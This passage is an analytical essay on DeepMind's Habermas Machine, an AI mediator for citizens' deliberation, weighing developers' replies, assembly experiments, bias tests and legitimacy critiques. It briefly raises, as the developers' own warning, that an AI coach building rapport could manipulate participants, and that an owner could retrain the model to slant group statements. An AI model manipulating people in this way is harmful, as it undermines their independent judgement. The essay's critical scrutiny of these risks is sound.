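But privacy also removes a useful pressure. Someone who has to defend a proposal in front of the people it would hurt has a reason to look for arguments those people could accept. A participant typing alone can write "I don't want to pay for it". The machine may turn this into something more considerate even though the participant hasn't considered anyone else.

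The developers' second reply is that they aim for common ground, which is less than full agreement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues take the term from linguistics and connect it to two ideas from democratic theory. The first is economising on disagreement, in which a group works out exactly what it disagrees about so that it has less to dispute in a later vote or negotiation. The second is meta-consensus, in which people who dislike a result still accept it as legitimate because the process was fair. They describe the machine's statements as proposals for people to criticise, refine, and approve or reject, and say the system isn't meant to produce binding policy.

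This is a good answer to the charge that the machine treats agreement as the end of politics, but it also weakens the case for calling the process deliberation. If a group statement is material for a later discussion, much of the deliberating happens in that discussion. Sætra mentions a school of thought that judges deliberation across a whole political system instead of one event at a time, which may support the developers' position more than his own. A private step could improve a system in which people also meet and argue, even if it wouldn't count as deliberation by itself.

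The third reply is based on surveys of participants after the sessions. Most felt that they had influenced the outcome, and almost none felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They also often said that they had learned about the issue and about other people's views, and that they liked the process. These self-reports partly answer Sætra's question about whether participants come away understanding opposing views better, although people can learn what the other side thinks without respecting or trusting anyone on it.

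Tessler, Evans and colleagues also cite research on Stanford University's online platform for deliberative polls, in which a representative sample learns about an issue and discusses it in small groups. Participants there rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one, including for whether they had learned about people very different from themselves. The developers take this as a sign that AI mediation can engage people. However, the Stanford participants talked to one another by video while the software managed the discussion. The result supports using AI to help people talk to each other, but provides little evidence about a process in which participants never talk.

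Their fourth reply, which comes closest to the critics' position, is that a human facilitator could ask the machine for draft statements, edit them and bring them to the group. The members would then argue about the drafts in person, and the machine would save the facilitator some time. This fits Sætra's conclusion that AI should support the human side of deliberation without replacing it. But DeepMind's experiments tested the machine as the mediator, so they don't show how well it would work as a facilitator's assistant.

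The developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent from digital deliberation, and that the anonymity of caucus mediation limits them further. Written text also lacks tone of voice, facial expressions and other nonverbal cues. They argue that how much these losses matter depends on the purpose of the deliberation. People trying to end a conflict may need trust above all, while a committee may mainly need wording that its members can sign. They consider it an empirical question whether relationships are essential to a good proposal or to its lasting acceptance. They also accept that a policy people support in principle could fail in practice if those people don't trust each other.

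They weigh these losses against the interests of people who aren't in the room. A citizens' assembly may do its members a lot of good, but its recommendations can affect millions of others who had no chance to take part. At the event The GovLab covered, Bakker said that meaningful deliberation is becoming increasingly difficult. For most people, the realistic alternative to the machine may be a poll or an online argument, and the machine compares better with those than with a well-run assembly.

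An experiment could test much of this. Researchers could randomly assign some groups to talk, some to use the machine and some to do both, then measure what members think of each other and of the statement. If they asked again six months later, they would learn which agreements had lasted.

Zaghouani proposes a compromise that gives participants more control over the text. Each draft would include a line naming the value conflicts it leaves unresolved. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, normally up to three times a round, with extra challenges for people whose views are under-represented. They would also have to ratify the final statement and could veto it. The proposal is a blueprint and has no results so far. It would let people dispute what the machine wrote about them, which answers part of Palomo Hernández's complaint, but they could still complete the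 process without talking to each other.

### Preparing people to talk, or talking for them

Two projects from 2026 take the idea in opposite directions. In the first, researchers used AI to help people reflect on an issue before discussing it with others. The experiment had 1,173 participants in 391 groups of three. Discussion quality was 0.31 standard deviations higher than in groups that hadn't reflected beforehand. If scores are normally distributed, that would move a median group to about the 62nd percentile.

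That is a modest gain, and some of it might come from a few minutes of quiet thought, since the comparison is with no reflection. Still, the result is encouraging for people who want AI to support conversation, because participants used the software before the discussion and then had to explain themselves and answer each other. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest a similar role for AI as a coach that asks people clarifying questions and helps them express their views before the group meets. They warn that a coach that builds rapport with someone could also manipulate them.

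People using the Habermas Machine write the opinions and critiques and judge the statements themselves, whereas Habermolt delegates the deliberation to AI agents that can take part on their users' behalf. This is attractive because few people have time to deliberate about every decision that affects them, and an agent could represent them on hundreds.

The project shows that developers can build a process of this kind with very little human conversation in it. It doesn't show that users get what Sætra and Garson want from deliberation, and it is hard to see how they could without following the discussion so closely that they lost most of the time they had saved. Members of parliament also argue on behalf of busy voters, but a member who changes position can explain why to the voters and may lose their seat over it. If two agents persuade each other, their users may still disagree as they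 did before.

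## Could its results be trusted and legitimate in a real citizens' assembly?

### The virtual citizens' assembly

DeepMind came closest to a real citizens' assembly with an online exercise in 2023, which Tessler and colleagues call a virtual citizens' assembly. They recruited 200 people representative of the UK population and had them use the Habermas Machine for an hour a week over three weeks. The participants worked through nine questions, with about 20 minutes for each.

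Opinion shifted considerably on some questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. If all 200 people answered both times, those are net shifts of 24 and 30 people. The new majority on asylum would have disappeared if two people had answered the other way.

At the February 2025 talk that The GovLab covered, a political scientist asked how AI mediation compares with traditional deliberation on polarised subjects such as Brexit. Tessler replied that it had produced small but significant shifts, but that deeply entrenched issues remained largely unaffected. Asylum is also contentious in British politics, though, so it may be difficult to tell in advance on which issues opinions will shift.

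A real assembly would also have spent much of its time learning. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which began in 2016, heard from a range of experts, for example. The virtual assembly had no expert testimony and no stage for establishing facts, so participants could draw only on what they already knew and what the machine passed on from the others. If most of a group shared a false belief about how many people claim asylum, the group statement could easily have repeated it.

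Tessler, Evans and colleagues say they deliberately left the quality of information out of the design so they could concentrate on combining opinions fairly. They suggest a later system could answer members' questions using a set of balanced documents or a web search. They also warn that a machine that corrects people could unfairly silence minority views.

Both of the shifts above were towards positions more common on the left, which raises the question of whether the machine pushed people there. Tessler and colleagues tested whether bias in its statements was related to the change in participants' positions and found no statistically significant link (P = 0.152). If there were no link, chance would still produce an apparent one at least this strong about 15% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they call a result significant.

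The test gives no good reason to think that slanted statements moved people, but it doesn't rule it out. In a standard two-sided test, a P value of 0.152 puts the estimate about 1.4 standard errors from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to more than twice the estimate, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a modest one. A slant that moved opinion by a point or two would be hard to detect among 200 people, but it could still change the result on a question as close as the one on asylum.

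### Who could tilt the result

Mary Harrington, writing in UnHerd, raised the possibility that the machine or its owner might slant the group statements. An owner could do this by retraining the model so that more of the 16 drafts leaned one way, and participants would still vote freely among the drafts that reached them. The bias check covered one version of the machine in one exercise, so a new version would need a new check.

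The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg were more concerned about how participants see the machine. In May 2025 they responded to the DeepMind study in a letter to Science, "AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes". According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a short notice from the research group MINT, they argue that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as how it ranks statements and how its developers tuned the model. They call for research into how such perceptions affect the outcome.

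In *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, the Substack writer mattdpearce quotes part of the letter. Cohen and Kugelberg point out that different voting procedures can produce very different collective choices from the same inputs, and that changing the model's parameters "would shift which statements are selected as most representative".

They are right about the voting procedure. In the earlier voting-age example, the Schulze method and the proportional veto picked different winners from the same rankings. The developers call the rule a transparent lever, and it is transparent to someone who reads the technical paper, but an assembly member who sees only the finished paragraph may not know that another rule would have produced a different one.

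In the Communications of the ACM post, Sætra also feared that people would defer to a machine because they think it neutral. It is less clear how far they do. Faith in machines probably doesn't explain much of the Habermas Machine's win over human mediators, because DeepMind hadn't explicitly mentioned AI to those participants, but a real assembly would have to tell its members that AI was involved.

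*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* suggests that an AI label can reduce trust. Participants discussed such beliefs with a language model that the researchers labelled as either an AI or a human. People who saw the AI label rated their partner as less neutral, by about half a standard deviation. Within that group, however, people more inclined to think of machines as objective also tended to see the chatbot as more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and to change their beliefs more (0.33). Deference may therefore be a problem with only some people, which an average would hide. This is only indirect evidence about a mediator, since the chatbot was talking people out of a belief.

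Participants could also tilt the result by misstating their views. Suppose four members of a group score 0.3 on the scale from "no" to "yes" that DeepMind used to place texts, and the fifth scores 0.6. A group statement at the average would score 0.36. If the fifth member exaggerates their view to score 1.0, the average rises to 0.44, which is closer to their real view.

The machine is somewhat harder to manipulate than that, because participants rank the winning drafts themselves and the other four can vote down one they dislike. Rankings also prevent anyone from gaining by exaggerating how strongly they prefer one draft to another. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that with three or more options, any ordinary ranked voting rule short of dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences.

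Members who used the machine every week might also learn how it responds. They could notice, for example, that complaining works, since the minority's weight went up after the critique round. Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that the machine relies on people being sincere and that its complexity makes the effects of strategic behaviour hard to predict. They want researchers to study when lying would help a participant, and to carry out red teaming, in which testers try to break or exploit a system. The experiments provide little evidence about this because no public decision depended on them. If an assembly were choosing the site of a new prison, people who lived nearby would have a strong reason to exaggerate.

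### Who would agree to take part

DeepMind's participants had already agreed to take part in a study, so their reactions don't show how many people would turn down an invitation to an assembly that used AI. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested this with a February 2025 survey of 1,850 adults in Germany, using quotas for age, gender, region and education to make the sample representative.

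Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, drawn at random from a list of twelve that included summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. The survey randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in joining such a session and how good they expected it to be.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that 47.4% were willing to take part when humans did the task, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The average fall in willingness was modest, at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The share who expected good deliberation, measured by an index that covered fairness, trust and room for different views, fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. Among the reasons given by 761 people who had shown no interest at least once, distrust or fear of AI accounted for 45%, and 13% said they preferred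 dealing with humans.

An organiser could make up the numbers by inviting nearly a fifth more people, but correcting for who was missing would be harder. The drop was larger among people who see AI as a risk to society, and smaller among those who see benefits in it or think it could have something like a personality. Attitudes to technology in general made no detectable difference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this split over AI a new deliberative divide, and say it cuts across education and social background.

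An assembly could match the census closely and still have too few members who distrust AI. This might matter little in an assembly on speed limits, but it would be a serious flaw in one on AI regulation. Organisers could recruit for a balance of attitudes to AI, as well as for age and education.

The survey is a limited guide to the Habermas Machine. Respondents read one-sentence descriptions and never used a system, and each of them saw both AI and human versions, which may have sharpened the contrast. The closest tasks on the list, summarising content and aggregating opinions, are only parts of what the machine does. People who used the machine often said they liked it. This need not contradict the survey, because people may enjoy a tool once they have tried it and still avoid an event that advertises it.

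### Whose process would it be?

The public, including the great majority who took no part, would also have to accept the result. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) argues that people need to be able to see how their contributions shaped the outcome. In a hypothetical example, a state receives 15,000 responses on healthcare in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Many of the Spanish responses are about undocumented residents' access to care, but the AI summary folds them into a general category on access and affordability. Neither participants nor organisers can easily tell that this has happened.

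In a group of five, members can compare the Habermas Machine's statement with what they wrote and then object, but they can't see how it predicted their votes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing participants these predictions so that they can correct them. This would help members but do little for people outside the group.

Outsiders would have to rely on someone else to check the system. Weinberg argues that parliaments and local governments mostly lack the staff to do this, and that they routinely waive their rights to audit a vendor's algorithms or exercise them poorly. There are international norms for monitoring electoral technology, but no established standard for AI in deliberation. Weinberg proposes that public bodies reject any tool unless independent testers show that it protects dissenting and uncommon views about as well as human synthesis does.

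Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that citizens' assemblies already treat people as isolated individuals and exclude political conflict, and that AI adds to this while appearing to fix smaller problems such as cost and scale. They see this as the main problem and don't think better testing would solve it. They also object to the machine's owner, Google, which is one of the companies that shape public debate online. They think such companies use deliberative projects to make a profit-seeking business look democratic.

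Some of their evidence comes from the European Citizens' Panels, which bring together randomly chosen residents of the European Union. At a 2023 panel on virtual worlds, which they observed and assisted, the organisers gave members goggles so that members could meet as avatars in a virtual version of the European Commission. Almost all of the session took place by ordinary video call instead, and the equipment created extra obstacles for older and less technical members. At another panel, on studying and training abroad, organisers used the image generator DALL-E to picture the people the policy was meant to help. Several of the pictures showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel.

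In these examples, organisers chose technology that didn't help. That is a fair warning, but it gives little evidence about a tool that does help. The argument about ownership is harder to dismiss. It counts against DeepMind running the machine for a government, but not necessarily against a public body running an open version. Weinberg is also concerned about private control and recommends investing in open-source public platforms.

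Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han are more sympathetic to the machine, which they call "something genuinely new in the world". They object to the idea behind much of the research on AI and deliberation, which is of democracy as individuals setting aside their interests and reasoning together. They argue that people form their views in groups, such as unions, churches and parties, and that these groups compete for power. Democracy lasts only if the losers think they have a reasonable chance of winning later, and Farrell and Han doubt that a temporary assembly can do much to create that confidence.

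The developers and these critics both cite the United States' change to its rules for allocating donated kidneys, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code*. Tessler, Evans and colleagues treat it as a success whose only serious limitation was that it took 20 years. Farrell and Han, who say it took a decade, think the length helped it work, because doctors, patients and donor families had to keep dealing with each other and over time became a community that could live with a compromise.

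If a machine had produced the same formula in an afternoon and everyone had accepted it, many patients would have benefited sooner. Farrell and Han give a good reason to doubt that they would have accepted it. But the example can't show how much of the delay was necessary, and people died waiting for a fairer system. A machine that shortened the drafting and left the groups to bargain over the drafts might have saved some of that time.

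mattdpearce, a former labour organiser, makes a similar argument from experience. A well-run union surveys its members, holds meetings and elects leaders, who look for positions that at least 90% of members can support. Members learn to disagree and compromise along the way, and the minority has a reason to honour the result. mattdpearce expects AI mediation to weaken those skills and to give power to whoever controls the algorithm, chooses the participants and sets the terms of debate.

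Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik's point about institutions and elites, which Philip Ball had quoted, also applies to citizens' assemblies. They made it in *Public opinion alone won’t save democracy* (2024), a commentary published in Science in the same month as the DeepMind paper. Members of an assembly can agree on every word of a statement and still achieve nothing if ministers ignore it. Any assembly faces this problem, with or without AI, and a better statement does little to solve it.

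### The developers' conditions and use so far

Tessler, Evans and colleagues want participants in any real use to reflect the population that a policy would affect, which means recruiting people who are hard to reach and helping those who struggle with technology. The machine's training did not meet this standard, since it used a convenience sample of 2,110 people that under-represented over-65s.

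The developers also want the machine to be part of a larger process, so that its statements remain proposals. In a negotiation between parties or countries, every side would have to agree beforehand to use AI, and negotiators might still use existing methods to settle the details of high-stakes agreements. After deployment, someone would have to keep monitoring the system and intervene when it went wrong. The developers leave open who should train and run it, how to keep it secure and how to protect participants' privacy.

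In *A fair Habermas machine should account for unequal stakes*, a letter on Science's website, Spang and Coeckelbergh call for another condition, that the machine account for some people having more at stake than others. This is close to Melanie Garson's concern about small minorities who are disproportionately affected.

A competent organiser could arrange most of these conditions, but an assembly can't enforce good faith, and the temptation to misstate one's views grows with the stakes. The developers ask whether people would still act in good faith when a real decision depended on the result, and whether trust in the machine could survive a political fight. Treating statements as proposals may also be hard, because members who receive a fluent draft on the last afternoon of an assembly may not want to rewrite it.

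The developers think some of the most practical early uses may be in smaller bodies, such as school boards, neighbourhood associations and university governance. Members could compare the machine's drafts with their usual way of working, and a bad statement would generally do less harm than in national policy.

According to Oleart and Palomo Hernández, the machine's designers say they don't intend to use it publicly. As of December 2026, no citizens' assembly appears to have used it. However, DeepMind has published the questions and data from the experiments, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that someone could build a similar system by prompting ordinary chatbots.

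Governments have already used other AI tools to handle public input. Weinberg describes Engaged California, a state programme whose first topic was rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to help analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. These projects show that officials are willing to use AI to make sense of what residents write, but asking a group to endorse a text that AI has written for it is a bigger step.

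Equality by Lot, which supports choosing representatives by lot, mostly relayed MIT Technology Review's account and took no position on whether assemblies should use the machine. Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who have seen assemblies from the inside, expect the consultancies that run them to adopt AI because it makes their work easier.
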